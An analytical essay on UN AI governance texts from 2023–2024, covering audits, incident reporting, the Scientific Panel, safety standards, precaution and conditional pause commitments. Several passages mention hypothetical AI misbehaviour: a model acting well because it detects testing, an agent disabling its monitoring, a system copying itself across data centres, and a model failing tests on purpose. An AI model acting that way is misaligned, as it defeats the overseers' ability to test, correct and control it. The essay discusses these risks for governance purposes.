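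Audits only partly work as a shared remedy for bias and loss of control. An auditor looking for bias can run the same set of cases through a model and compare the results by group. An auditor looking for loss of control has to consider that the model may behave well because it detects that it is being tested, and the auditor may need access to the model's internal workings. One institution could do both audits, but a certificate for bias would be weak evidence about loss of control. Auditing a model would also reveal little about how a police force uses it.

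In 2026, the Scientific Panel warned in its preliminary report that developers still conduct many of the safety assessments of their own systems, according to Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*.

### Incidents and whistleblowers

The third action the institute proposed was for states and companies to share AI incidents publicly and adopt interoperable reporting standards, so that reports from different countries can be compared. It asked for special consideration for low- and middle-income countries, where many incidents go unreported.

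Its model was the European Union's planned AI database, which is a poor example because the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act made that database a public register of high-risk systems. Companies were to report serious incidents separately, to national authorities.

Shared reporting works well for harms that happen often. If ten hospitals report that the same model misreads scans of darker skin, an eleventh can stop using it. Large-scale loss of control might happen only once, so the useful reports would be about near misses, such as an AI agent that tries to disable its monitoring during a test and fails. It is unclear whether the institute's scheme would include these, because the institute wrote of "incidents of AI harm", which suggests that harm must already have occurred, but also of learning about "failure modes", which suggests a wider scope. A reporting standard would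 have to settle this, and companies would have a reason to prefer the narrower definition.

Governments were still discussing incident sharing three years later. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) lists it among the main AI topics at talks that France held with other advanced economies.

The institute included whistleblower rights under this action. It wrote in the main text that human rights bodies "could" take up the cause of people who work on advanced AI systems, but in the overview table that they "should". These bodies can mostly only make recommendations, while national lawmakers have the power to stop an employer from firing or suing a whistleblower.

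This remedy probably supports the shared-causes argument better than any of the others. An engineer may know that a model discriminates or that it deceived its testers, and in both cases outsiders cannot act because the company has kept the information to itself. Again, the argument does not extend to surveillance, since the person with something to reveal may work at an interior ministry and have no connection with the developer.

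### Standards that differ but fit together

The fourth action concerns technical standards for safe AI. The institute wanted organisations such as ISO and IEC, which publish voluntary international standards, to promote cooperation on AI safety. The standards would have to be interoperable but not uniform, so countries could keep their own values and regulations. The institute thought this would avoid a race to the bottom, in which countries weaken their rules to attract companies. UN offices would help by bringing people together.

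Interoperability is a realistic aim given what states will accept, and it suits privacy or bias, where countries can live with different rules. It suits loss of control less well, because if an AI system copies itself from a data centre in a country with weak rules to servers elsewhere, strict rules in the neighbouring country offer limited protection. Interoperability also does not stop a race to the bottom, since two weak standards can be compatible. Stopping one would take a minimum standard that every country has to meet, which the institute did not ask for.

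The institute cited Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic, as private innovation that standard-setters could draw on, and described it as "a set of hard-coded rules". In fact, Anthropic gives the model written principles and trains it to criticise and revise its own answers using them. The model learns a tendency to follow the principles, but this can fail. Diplomats who took the description literally might have concluded that engineers could program a foundation model to be safe and that there was no alignment problem left to solve.

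The table also lists standards under "risk-informed development", the institute's term for treating AI's dangers and its benefits to poorer countries as one subject. For this approach, the institute drew on a framework from the UN Development Programme and on work at Oxford on "differential technological development", the idea that societies should speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. The institute stressed that aligned AI could greatly help development. This argument was likely to appeal to the many governments that care more about access to AI than about its risks.

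### The zero draft of April 2024

States received the zero draft of the Compact on 1 April 2024. Digital Watch's *(3rd meeting) Global Digital Compact* records that the ambassadors in charge scheduled a first reading for 12 April and took written input until 18 April. The Simon Institute wrote a seven-page response. SebastianSchmidt (2024) gives a self-described "imperfect summary" of it in *Release of UN's draft related to the governance of AI*, a forum post of 27 April. The points below follow that summary, so the institute's own wording may have been stronger, weaker or more detailed.

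According to SebastianSchmidt, the institute counted four new entities or mechanisms in the draft. These are most likely the four in this table, which come from the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024).

| Proposal | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| International Scientific Panel on AI | Assess risks and opportunities; warn early where necessary | Reports every six months |
| Global dialogue on AI governance | Build shared understandings; promote standards for the safety of non-military AI | Yearly, with experts from government AI safety institutes, companies, universities and civil society |
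| Global Fund for AI and Emerging Technologies | Support data sets, computing capacity and training | Voluntary contributions; target of 100 million US dollars at launch in 2025 |
| Digital office in the UN Secretariat | Coordinate UN work on digital technology | The Secretary-General to submit a detailed plan |

According to SebastianSchmidt, the institute liked the draft's ambition and precision, and thought the new bodies took it beyond vague principles. It also approved of the effort to strengthen existing institutions and avoid overlap. The draft does name existing programmes to build on, including ITU's AI for Good conference. The praise for precision seems a little generous, since the draft set how often the panel would report but left its membership and working methods to later talks.

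Two of the institute's 2023 requests have counterparts in the draft. States would call on standard-setting organisations to harmonise AI standards that uphold safety, and would commit to more capacity-building, though mainly for countries rather than the UN's own staff. The draft does not provide for independent audits of AI models, AI incident reporting or whistleblower protection. None of these is among the four gaps that SebastianSchmidt lists, so the institute may have dropped these requests or made them in a passage that the summary leaves out.

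One of the four gaps was that the draft treated AI as a single technology. The institute wanted it to distinguish narrow AI, which does one kind of task, from advanced AI, so that states could share the benefits of narrow AI widely and take more care with advanced AI. A tool that identifies crop diseases from photographs needs few safeguards, and there is little reason to delay it over fears about frontier AI. But a farmer can also send the photograph to a general-purpose model, which makes the distinction harder to apply. Governments without such models might then suspect that "advanced" was a label for whatever richer countries did not want to share. The draft's proposed fund already favoured cheaper and safer uses, since it would support computing capacity to apply existing models to local data.

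The institute also wanted states to agree on red lines, meaning prohibitions on specified AI uses or behaviours. SebastianSchmidt explains them as thresholds beyond which the risks would be unacceptable. This went well beyond the 2023 submission, which relied on audits, standards and disclosure and did not propose to forbid any system. Someone would also have to measure these thresholds. The draft's scientific panel could have helped by supporting common methods of assessment, but it would have had no power to act on a breach.

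The request to recognise the Global South's contribution to the AI supply chain has less to do with catastrophe. People in poorer countries mine minerals for computer hardware and label training data, but the draft mostly presents those countries as recipients of help. The institute did much the same in 2023, when it proposed scholarships for their experts to study in richer cities. Recognition requires no funding, but it could strengthen these countries' claim to a say in how others govern the technology.

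The institute found that the draft did not specify where or how the international community would make decisions about AI. SebastianSchmidt writes that it wanted the Compact to become a promising "regime complex", a political science term for a set of overlapping institutions with none in overall charge. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) also expected AI governance to take this form, and warned that states would have to manage the resulting fragmentation. Under the draft, the panel would make assessments and the dialogue would host discussions, but neither could make decisions. States would recognise the UN's "central role" in "supporting" international AI governance, wording that does not specify whom the UN would support.

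The vagueness may have been deliberate. Devex's *Biden administration douses UN's AI governance aspirations* reported American resistance to a larger UN role before the talks resumed on 2 May, and quoted the sentence about the UN's central role. The United States would have had much more to object to if the draft had said where binding decisions would be made.

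## What the Global Digital Compact adopted

World leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact on 22 September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future, the Summit's main agreement. In the Compact's fifth objective, which covers AI (paragraphs 50 to 63), states committed to create a scientific body and called for shared safety standards, as groups concerned with large-scale risk had asked. They agreed on nothing about AI incident reporting, whistleblowers or a forum for auditors, and during the negotiation they removed some of the zero draft's most useful wording on safety.

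### Four revisions and two broken silences

The ambassadors of Sweden and Zambia ran the talks and issued three revisions, dated 15 May, 26 June and 11 July 2024. They put the third, the United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024), under a silence procedure, which treats a text as agreed unless a government objects by a deadline. Governments objected. Derechos Digitales' *Civil Society Joint Brief on the UN Global Digital Compact* (2024), issued on 19 July, complained that the third revision was not yet public, unlike the earlier ones. A group without a friendly delegation therefore had no official way to see the text it wanted to change.

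The fourth revision followed in late August. DENIC, the registry for German internet addresses, describes it in *Current Happenings in the Internet Governance Context in August 2024* (2024) as only slightly different from the third. Governments broke the silence again, and a blog post by Surasky (2024) names Syria, Iran, Russia, Venezuela, Nicaragua and India as the objectors. Their demands had little to do with AI safety. They wanted the Compact to mention technology companies' respect for national laws and a prohibition on "unilateral coercive measures", the UN's usual term for sanctions that one state imposes on another.

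Russia also submitted an amendment to the Pact at the opening of the Summit, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States*. The Assembly still adopted the Compact without a vote, as Davies (2024) reported for Euronews.

The AI text changed little after the third revision in July. The AI objective in that revision is very close to the adopted one, though its paragraph numbers are one lower. Anyone who wanted to change the wording on AI risk had to do so between April and early July.

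### The language of risk

In paragraph 3 of the adopted text, states recognise that emerging technologies bring "new risks for humanity, some of which are not yet fully known". The United Nations zero draft had almost the same sentence at the start of its AI objective. Negotiators moved it to the introduction, where it covers emerging technologies in general. States also say there that they need to identify and mitigate risks and ensure human oversight of technology.

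The AI objective is narrower. Paragraph 50 supports a "risk-based approach", and paragraph 51 declares an urgent need to assess the opportunities and risks of AI for sustainable development and for the well-being and rights of individuals. The equivalent sentence in the first revision referred to risks to "all societies and individuals", but the mention of societies was removed in the second revision. The adopted wording does not exclude catastrophes such as an engineered pandemic, since these would also damage individual well-being. But it more readily suggests harms such as an automated system refusing someone a benefit, and it fits poorly with the principle in the Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) joint submission that developers should analyse risks to society as a whole.

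Neither the Compact nor its zero draft mentions loss of control, catastrophic harm or existential risk. FLI and the Simon Institute had also avoided most of these terms in 2023.

The Compact comes closest to addressing loss of control in paragraph 55(d), where states promise to promote "robust human oversight of AI systems". The clause first appeared in the second revision of the draft, dated 26 June, so it was a gain from the negotiation, though it is as vague as the same phrase in resolution 79/325. Human oversight was also a standard demand well beyond AI safety circles. UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which the Compact cites, already calls for it.

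Paragraph 4 limits the whole Compact to the "non-military domain". In the zero draft, "non-military" applied only to safety standards that the global dialogue would promote. The adopted limit puts autonomous weapons and nuclear command outside the Compact. It also leaves general-purpose models only partly covered, because a company can sell the same model to a hospital and an army.

### What happened to the Scientific Panel

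Paragraph 56(a) commits states to establish an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI within the UN. This is the most important match with the 2023 submissions. Over successive drafts, states made the Panel more acceptable by specifying less about it.

| Text | The Panel's task | Reports and warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 49(a) | Assess risks and opportunities; support common assessment methods and definitions | Every six months, with early warning "as necessary" |
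| First revision, 53(a) | The same for AI and other emerging technologies; contribute to "mitigation measures" | Reports at no fixed interval; no early warning |
| Second revision, 54(a) | Assess impact and risks of AI; identify knowledge gaps | Yearly reports |
| Third revision, 55(a) | "Promote scientific understanding" through assessments of impact, risks and opportunities | Not mentioned |
| Adopted text, 56(a) | As in the third revision | Not mentioned |

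The early-warning role was probably the greatest loss for groups worried about catastrophe. If researchers found that a new model could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, a body with a duty to warn would have a reason to tell governments at once, while a body that only assesses might wait for its next report. The role also had support outside AI safety groups. The South Centre (2024), an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, called the proposed Panel timely because it would serve as a global early-warning system.

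The common assessment methods also mattered because, without them, laboratories in China and the United States can test similar models in different ways, and governments cannot easily compare the results. The first revision briefly included "mitigation measures", which would have expanded the Panel's work from describing dangers to helping work out what to do about them.

In return, states gained "balanced geographic representation" on the Panel, a phrase added in the second revision. The adopted text also puts "Independent" in the Panel's name, whereas the zero draft used the word to describe the Panel's assessments. Both changes could make governments more willing to believe an unwelcome finding.

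Paragraph 57 asks for a further process to write the Panel's terms of reference. The zero draft provided for such a process too, but it also specified six-monthly reports and early warning. The plan to write the terms later therefore does not by itself explain why the adopted text omits these details. Presumably some governments did not want to commit in advance to a panel with those duties.

### From a contact group to an open dialogue

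The Global Dialogue on AI Governance changed more between drafts than the Panel did. The first revision replaced the zero draft's yearly meeting of experts with an International Contact Group of government officials responsible for AI safety and governance. The second revision restored the Dialogue as a meeting of member states to share "emerging best practices", but dropped the reference to the officials' safety expertise.

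Paragraph 56(b) of the adopted text opens the Dialogue to governments and "all relevant stakeholders", to be held alongside existing UN meetings. It does not set how often the Dialogue meets or assign it any safety task.

The contact group might have served the safety groups' aims best, because officials who test frontier AI could have compared results and debated which safeguards work. But few countries had an AI safety institute in 2024, so many governments would have had no equivalent specialists to send. That was hard to reconcile with the "full and equal representation of all countries" promised in the second revision. The adopted Dialogue lets more countries take part, along with groups outside government, but its agenda is much less focused.

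### Safety standards, from "harmonization" to "interoperable"

The Simon Institute asked in 2023 for safety standards that work together across borders without being uniform. The zero draft went further on this point by calling on standard-setting organisations to promote the "harmonization" of AI standards that uphold safety, which suggests making national standards more alike.

The first revision replaced harmonisation with the "development and application" of standards. The second specified "interoperable AI standards" and suggested that organisations collaborate through the World Standards Cooperation, a partnership of three international standards bodies. The third removed the reference to the partnership. Paragraph 58 of the adopted text keeps the call for interoperable standards and lists safety first among the things they should uphold, followed by reliability, sustainability and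 human rights.

Here the wording did move towards what a safety group had asked for, but this is weak evidence of influence. "Interoperability" already appeared in several parts of the zero draft, and any government that disliked adopting another country's rules had a reason to prefer it to harmonisation.

States also dropped a commitment of their own on standards. In the first two revisions, they promised to support "interoperable norms, safety standards as well as risk management". The third revision replaced this with a weaker promise of "sharing best practices and promoting common understanding", which remains in paragraph 55(b) of the adopted text. Governments ask standards organisations to work on safety but do not promise to support common safety standards themselves.

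### Capacity building and the lost fund

Four of the fourteen AI paragraphs, 60 to 63, cover capacity building. In them, states encourage partnerships for education and training, promise to use existing UN programmes, and support cooperation on data sets and affordable computing power. They also encourage investment, especially from companies and philanthropists.

The zero draft and first revision proposed a Global Fund with 100 million US dollars at launch. The second revision kept the fund but removed the amount. The third replaced the fund with an invitation to the Secretary-General to develop "innovative financing options". Paragraph 63 of the adopted text asks him to take into account the Advisory Body's recommendations on a global fund. By naming their source, the states gave unusually direct evidence of where the idea came from. No passage in the AI objective similarly credits a submission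 from FLI or the Simon Institute.

Paragraph 60 also encourages access to "open AI models and systems", wording that the second revision introduced. Open models benefit poorer countries because researchers can adapt them without paying a foreign company for each use. But nobody can recall a dangerous model once others have downloaded it. States did not make the Simon Institute's distinction between narrow and advanced AI, which would have been most useful in paragraph 60.

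### The requests beside the adopted text

The table shows how far the United Nations text meets nine requests from 2023 and four that the Simon Institute made in 2024. A paragraph number beside "absent" refers to the closest passage in that text, or to the one that rules out the request.

| Request | Grade | Paragraph | What states agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific body | Adopted | 56(a) | A Panel to assess impact, risks and opportunities |
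| Incident reporting | Absent | 55(b) | Sharing best practices, with no mention of accidents |
| Auditing forum | Absent | 32 | A call for companies to publish auditable reports |
| Model monitoring | Adopted in weaker form | 55(a), 56(a) | General assessments, with no duty on developers to disclose |
| Whistleblower protection | Absent | None | Nothing |
| Research and development rules | Adopted in weaker form | 36(c) | Safeguards in model training against harmful content |
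| Ban on non-human control of nuclear launches | Absent | 4 | The Compact excludes military uses |
| Safety standards | Adopted | 58 | A call for interoperable standards that uphold safety |
| Capacity building | Adopted in weaker form | 60–63 | Training and access for developing countries; no scholarships or UN forecasters |
| Distinction between narrow and advanced AI (2024) | Absent | 50–63 | One set of provisions for all AI |
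| Red lines (2024) | Absent | None | Nothing |
| Recognition of the Global South's part in the AI supply chain (2024) | Absent | 53 | Help for developing countries to build AI capacities |
| A place for international decisions on AI (2024) | Absent | 54 | An "important role" for the UN |

Some of these grades depend on the version of the request. The scientific body matches the request in the main text of FLI's joint submission, but it falls short of those in FLI's own paper and the joint annex because paragraph 56(a) does not call for recommendations from the Panel.

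The grade for model monitoring is also fairly generous. A panel that assesses impact does part of the general monitoring proposed in the main text of FLI's joint submission. States did not adopt the more specific ideas in the annex, which were capability measurements and mandatory disclosure of audit results. The Compact therefore leaves the Panel dependent on what companies and national institutes choose to publish.

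The grade for research and development rules rests on paragraph 36(c), which is outside the AI objective. It calls on companies to counter potential harms from AI-generated content, for example by building "safeguards into AI model training processes". The zero draft's version mentioned labels and watermarks but not training. Adding training was an advance because training takes place before release, the stage at which one participant in FLI's consultation had found no public agreement on safety. But the harms the paragraph lists include hate speech and discrimination, and it has little bearing on a model that escapes its operators during a test. A stricter reader could fairly mark the request "absent".

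Paragraph 32 also comes close to the Simon Institute's proposal on auditing but does not adopt it. Companies are to work out accountability frameworks that include "auditable public reports". The proposal was about the auditors themselves, and a report can be auditable even if no one competent is available to audit it.

The drafts described the UN's authority in steadily more modest terms. The zero draft recognised the UN's "central role" in supporting international AI governance. That role became "vital" in the first revision, "critical" in the second and "important" in the third, and the adopted paragraph 54 keeps "important". The verbs became slightly stronger, giving the UN a part in "shaping" governance as well as supporting it. Still, no paragraph identifies a body that could decide, for example, whether a frontier system is too dangerous to deploy. Both the Simon Institute and ICT4Peace,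 a Swiss foundation that works on technology and peace, noticed this kind of gap. ICT4Peace objected that the zero draft had no recommendations for intergovernmental forums and no mechanism to hold states accountable for their digital conduct.

### Who else had asked

António Guterres is the most obvious other possible source of the wording in paragraph 55(d). In May 2023 he issued a policy brief on the Compact, *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All*, which was meant to support the negotiation, according to the United Nations page on the process. Global Policy Forum's *Global Policy UN Watch No.4* (2024) lists the brief among the background documents to the zero draft. Guterres asked for AI that is transparent, reliable, safe and under accountable human control, which is closer to paragraph 55(d) than most of what FLI and the Simon Institute wrote. He published the brief just after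 the deadline for submissions, so his staff could have drawn on the submissions, but they could equally have drawn on years of earlier UN work.

FLI acknowledged some of that work. Its March 2023 paper took the phrase "multi-stakeholder advisory body on global AI cooperation" from a 2021 UN document, which it cited in a footnote. The idea in FLI's submission was therefore already a UN proposal.

Governments had also supplied some of the language. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted resolution 78/265, led by the United States, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development. It too covered only non-military uses. On 1 July, ten days before the third revision of the Compact, the Assembly adopted a resolution led by China on AI capacity building. Because both countries had already backed these parts of the Compact, little advocacy from outside groups was needed.

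There were also many competing submissions. UNCTAD's *Global Digital Compact 'zero draft'* (2024), a set of slides shown to a UN science and technology commission, reports that the open call drew more than 400 contributions from over 6,000 entities. Komaitis counted only 178 written inputs, perhaps because the slides include other kinds of contribution. On either count, many people had a chance to ask for a scientific panel, safety standards or more training.

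The grades are consistent with this. States adopted the requests that had powerful or numerous supporters elsewhere and left out the more distinctive ones, such as a forum for AI auditors or protection for laboratory whistleblowers. If one of those distinctive requests had appeared in the second revision, it would have been much better evidence that somebody had read a submission and acted on it.

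### Too vague, or the price of agreement?

In its *Submission to the Global Digital Compact (GDC) zero draft* (2024), the human rights group Global Partners Digital applauded the draft for treating human rights as a principle that runs through every objective. By July, civil society groups were more critical. In a joint letter published by ECNL (2024), a European centre for non-profit law, they argued that the UN should consult widely on gaps in the existing system before proposing new bodies. This criticism applies to the AI text, which commits states to a Panel and a Dialogue but leaves their design for later. Paragraph 57 answers it only in part, because the consultation it provides for, on how the two bodies will work, comes after states have decided to create them.

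The Friedrich Naumann Foundation reports broader complaints that the Compact has too little basis in international human rights law and became vaguer as negotiators sought consensus. The AI objective is a good example. The zero draft had states "commit to adhere" to UNESCO's Recommendation on AI ethics, but the adopted paragraph 52 only has them take it into account. Paragraph 52 also requires "full respect" for international human rights law, but states already had those obligations, and the paragraph does not explain what they mean for an AI developer.

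Defenders of the Compact point out that it had no global alternative. Our Future Agenda's *Download on the Global Digital Compact* contrasts it with company self-regulation and regional laws such as the EU's AI Act, none of which covers the whole world. This is a strong argument for the Panel, because a government with no say in European law or a company's safety policy would have some say in how the UN assesses AI. It is a weaker defence of the Compact's vague language, because a text can apply everywhere and still require very little.

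The defence is also stronger for paragraph 57 than for paragraph 58. Paragraph 57 started the talks that produced resolution 79/325 within a year. Paragraph 58, on safety standards, set no deadline and assigned no one to check whether standards organisations had responded.

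## Researchers' submission on existential risk to the Advisory Body, 2024

In early 2024, seventeen researchers asked the Advisory Body to discuss the risk of human extinction at length in its Final Report. The Global Priorities Institute's *Input to UN Interim Report on Governing AI for Humanity* repeatedly uses the word "existential", which FLI and the Simon Institute had avoided in their 2023 submissions.

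Bradford Saad, a senior research fellow at GPI, wrote the text with assistance from his colleague Andreas Mogensen and from Jeff Sebo, who directed the Mind, Ethics, and Policy Program at New York University. Thirteen of the signatories worked at Oxford and four at New York University. They "broadly" agreed with the contents and did not speak for their institutions, so the submission is not an official GPI position. No signatory is listed with an affiliation to an AI company or computer science department, and the researchers relied on other people's work for their technical claims.

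### Six answers of 3,000 characters

The UN AI Advisory Body launched its Interim Report on 21 December 2023 and gave the public until 31 March 2024 to respond through an online form. It may have extended the deadline, since a commenter on the forum post *Have your say on the future of AI regulation* wrote that it had. The Body warned respondents that it would treat their answers as public, and asked them to be "succinct and concrete".

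Respondents could write up to 3,000 characters (roughly 500 words) under each heading and could leave any heading blank. The researchers answered under six headings.

| Heading on the form | What the researchers asked for |
|---|---|
| Opportunities and enablers | A more critical view of openness in AI |
| Risks and challenges | A direct statement on existential risk |
| Guiding principles | A precautionary principle; concern for those who cannot take part in governance |
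| Institutional functions | No promotion of open-source models; preparation for emergencies |
| Other comments on international governance | Attention to AI systems that might have moral standing |
| Any other feedback | More on moral standing; two extra topics for close study |

The submission's headings follow the chapters of the Interim Report. The researchers cited paragraph numbers, drafted replacement sentences and, for their two main requests, offered a milder alternative in case the Body refused. This made their requests easy to adopt, and it makes any influence easier to detect than in the 2023 submissions.

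Other groups used the same form to make quite different complaints. In *If you want to help humanity, don’t fall for “AI” hype* (2024), AlgorithmWatch accused the Body of a "false balance between risks and opportunities". The researchers also thought the Body had covered the benefits better than the dangers. But a reader who distrusts big claims about AI will probably distrust a claim about extinction too, so the two responses supported different conclusions.

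### The Interim Report on extinction and precaution

The UN AI Advisory Body mentioned existential risk in one sentence, at the end of paragraph 29, which is mostly about weapons and police surveillance. It noted "concern about uncontrollable or uncontainable AI" and the possibility that such AI "could pose an existential threat to humanity", adding in brackets "even if there are debates over whether and how to assess such threats".

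In paragraph 31, the Body observed that there was no consensus on how to assess or address AI risks. It then borrowed a precautionary principle from environmental policy and wrote that "scientific uncertainty about risks should not lead to governance paralysis".

The researchers had three objections to the sentence in paragraph 29. The sentence presented the threat indirectly, as a concern of unnamed people, called it only a possibility, and ended with a reservation that could lead readers to doubt whether it deserves attention at all. The researchers also listed places where they found the omission of existential risk conspicuous, including the Body's table of risks and its passage on emergencies.

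They were right about the gap in the table, and the table's design partly explains it. The Body sorted risks by who or what is vulnerable, with rows for individuals, groups, society, the economy, ecosystems and values. Extinction would affect all of these at once, so it has no obvious row.

Their complaint about emergencies is less fair. In paragraph 70 the Body wrote that it could not rule out "rogue AI escaping control and posing still larger risks". That sentence doesn't use the word "existential", but it plainly describes loss of control. Elsewhere the Body listed "off-switches" among the emergency measures that the world might develop within about three years.

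### A direct statement

The researchers proposed deleting the qualified sentence and adding a numbered paragraph near paragraph 31. The new paragraph would open with the claim that many experts believe AI "will pose an existential threat to humanity in the coming decades". It would then acknowledge disagreement about the probability, recommend precaution anyway, and compare AI with pandemics, climate catastrophe and nuclear war.

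The researchers' replacement has some of the faults they found in the original, since it also reports the threat as something other people believe and mentions a debate. But it attributes the belief to experts and cites two documents, a 2023 paper by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others, and a 2024 report commissioned by the US State Department. It also changes "could pose" to "will pose" and draws a practical conclusion from the debate, which the Body had only mentioned.

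"Will pose" is hard to justify, because by the researchers' own account the mainstream view is only that advanced AI "might" cause extinction or the collapse of civilisation. The Body could have addressed most of the complaint by keeping "could", naming who is concerned, and deleting the brackets.

As a milder alternative, the researchers asked the Body to acknowledge that different risks call for different levels of caution, and that extremely severe outcomes that are hard to reverse call for the most. A Body member who considered extinction far-fetched could have accepted this, since it also covers engineered pandemics. The researchers also wanted the Body to add existential risk to the topics it planned to study closely, which already included open source, finance and the future of work.

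### The Rio wording

The second main request was to make precaution a guiding principle, which the researchers adapted from Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). They attributed the declaration to the General Assembly, but a conference in Rio de Janeiro adopted it in June 1992 and the Assembly endorsed it that December, according to the United Nations Audiovisual Library of International Law's *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (2012).

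Under Principle 15, where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", states may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. The researchers kept the threshold and the reference to cost, but replaced "lack of full scientific certainty" with "scientific uncertainty concerning risks from AI".

Replacing "lack of full scientific certainty" with "scientific uncertainty" widens the principle. The original phrase suggests that the evidence is fairly good but incomplete, as it was for climate change in 1992. The new one also covers cases where experts disagree about whether there is any danger, and the researchers needed that wider scope for AI. They also left out the statement that states should apply precaution "according to their capabilities", which a government with few AI specialists might have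 wanted to keep.

The request went further than paragraph 31, where the Body had already mentioned precaution. A government can avoid "paralysis" by doing almost anything, such as publishing a strategy, but under the Rio formula it would need a better reason than uncertainty to delay a particular cost-effective measure. The researchers also named three applications: existential catastrophe, large-scale harm to vulnerable populations, and the release of model weights. In case the Body did not want a new principle, they suggested a sentence saying that the UN could help build consensus on precautions against the most severe risks.

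### Caution about releasing model weights

The researchers thought the Body was too favourable to openness and asked it to say that publishing a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, can spread dangerous abilities irreversibly. Anyone who has the weights can change the model and run it on their own computers.

They described three ways this can happen even if the model is safe when it is released. Users can remove its safeguards, fine-tune it (train it a little further) to bring out a dangerous ability that was present but hidden, or add an ability it never had, for example by connecting it to other software.

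The researchers therefore wanted the Body to drop the "responsible sharing" of open-source models from the functions of a future AI regime. They called its inclusion premature because the Body had itself written in paragraph 17 that the safety of open models was still under analysis. They instead proposed selective openness, in which a company offers wide access to safe services but does not release the weights.

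Selective openness would preserve many benefits, but it would leave users dependent on the company. A hospital in Malawi could lose access to a diagnostic service if the provider raised the price or withdrew it, but could keep using a model it had downloaded. The Body had compared shared models to generic medicines for a similar reason. The researchers did not discuss who would be worse off if weights were kept private.

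### Crisis simulations

The Body had proposed that some international institution coordinate the response to AI emergencies. The researchers wanted it to prepare for them as well, through exercises in which representatives of states and other organisations act out a crisis. They gave three scenarios:

- People discover that an open-source model poses a biosecurity risk.
- An AI system departs from its intended behaviour and launches cyberattacks or copies itself to other data centres.
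- Models show several signs of moral standing, and the public demands legislation at short notice.

The second is a loss-of-control scenario, and an exercise would quickly expose practical gaps. If the copies were running in four countries, officials would have to find out who could order each data centre to shut down, and whether and how fast that person would act on a warning from abroad. The answers would be useful even in an ordinary cyberattack. Of the researchers' requests, this one would probably cost the least and be the easiest for a sceptic to accept.

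### Conditional commitments

In a more ambitious request concerning competition between countries, the researchers suggested that states make "conditional commitments" about how they will respond if AI passes certain thresholds of capability or compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model). Possible responses included coordinated pauses in development, agreed limits on deployment, and strict international oversight of supply chains and safety testing. They did not specify the thresholds or say who would check compliance.

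President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which the researchers cited, already required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A conditional commitment would link such a threshold to a response by several states.

The numbers in the following example are illustrative and do not come from the submission. Suppose countries A and B host all the leading developers and agree on these terms.

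| Trigger | What both countries have promised |
|---|---|
| A developer plans a training run of more than 10^27 operations | The developer tells both governments and lets joint testers examine the model before release |
| In joint tests, the model copies itself to an outside server in at least 2 of 20 attempts | Neither country allows its release, or any larger training run, for 90 days |
| After the developer adds safeguards, the model fails in all 20 attempts | The pause ends early |

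A developer in country A then trains a model that copies itself in 3 of 20 attempts. Under the agreement, both countries pause, so A's government does not have to decide whether to stop its own company while companies in country B continue.

Whether two countries keep their promises to pause depends on what each could gain by cheating. Suppose a country scores 3 points if both pause, 1 if neither does, and 0 if it pauses alone. If *p* is the chance that the other country pauses, pausing is worth 3*p* on average.

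If carrying on alone is worth 2 points, carrying on is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1. Pausing is worth 3*p*, which is more whenever *p* is above one half, so a believable promise is enough. But if carrying on alone is worth 4 points, carrying on is worth 3*p* + 1, which is always more than pausing. Each country would break the agreement however much it trusted the other, unless cheating brought a penalty of more than 1 point. Losing access to advanced chips might be such a penalty, which is one reason oversight of supply chains could matter.

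It helps to agree on a pause before the threshold is crossed, while neither country knows whose developers will be ahead. Afterwards, the leader has the most to lose from pausing. A government that thinks the danger is imaginary should also find the promise easy to make, since it expects never to have to keep it.

Choosing the trigger is harder. Officials can measure compute fairly easily, but a large training run may produce a harmless model, and better methods may produce a dangerous one with less compute. A capability test measures the danger more directly, but testers can miss an ability, and a deceptive model might fail on purpose. The Body had asked the public what the "threshold or the trigger" for red lines should be, and how anyone would enforce them. The researchers outlined an answer to the first question but did not answer the second.

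### Testing the precautionary argument

The researchers' case for precaution is spread over several answers. Put together, it has five steps.

1. AI might cause human extinction or a similarly bad and irreversible outcome.
2. Experts disagree about how likely this is.
3. Where damage could be serious or irreversible, uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective prevention.
4. Some preventive measures are cost-effective.
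5. Governments should therefore take those measures now.

The first step needs evidence that extinction from AI is more than a bare possibility. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments do not worry much about extinction by alien invasion, which is also possible. The researchers behind the submission relied mainly on expert opinion, which carries some weight, but critics can reply that the experts are guessing.

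Most of the difficulty is in the fourth step, and the researchers gave no argument for it. A measure is cost-effective if the harm it is expected to prevent outweighs its cost. To work that out, a government needs the probability of the harm and the share of the risk the measure would remove. The researchers quoted precise survey figures on machine consciousness but gave no probability for extinction, although Toby Ord, one of the signatories, had published an estimate of 10% over the next century.

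In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) shows how much optimal spending depends on the probability of extinction. He counts only the lives of people alive today, valuing each at about $10 million. His baseline case assumes a 1% risk of extinction over the next decade. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, a country should spend 15.8% of its GDP on prevention every year. If the risk is 0.5%, the figure is 8.3%. Solving his equation for still lower risks gives zero spending at a risk of about 0.24%.

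Jones finds that spending at least 1% of GDP on reducing existential risk from AI is justified in most of the cases he tries. Stanford GSB (2026) put that at more than $310 billion a year for the United States. But forecasters disagree about the risk by enough to change how much spending is justified. In a 2022 forecasting tournament that Narayanan and Kapoor discuss, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median "superforecaster", a generalist with a strong record of predictions, put it at 0.38%.

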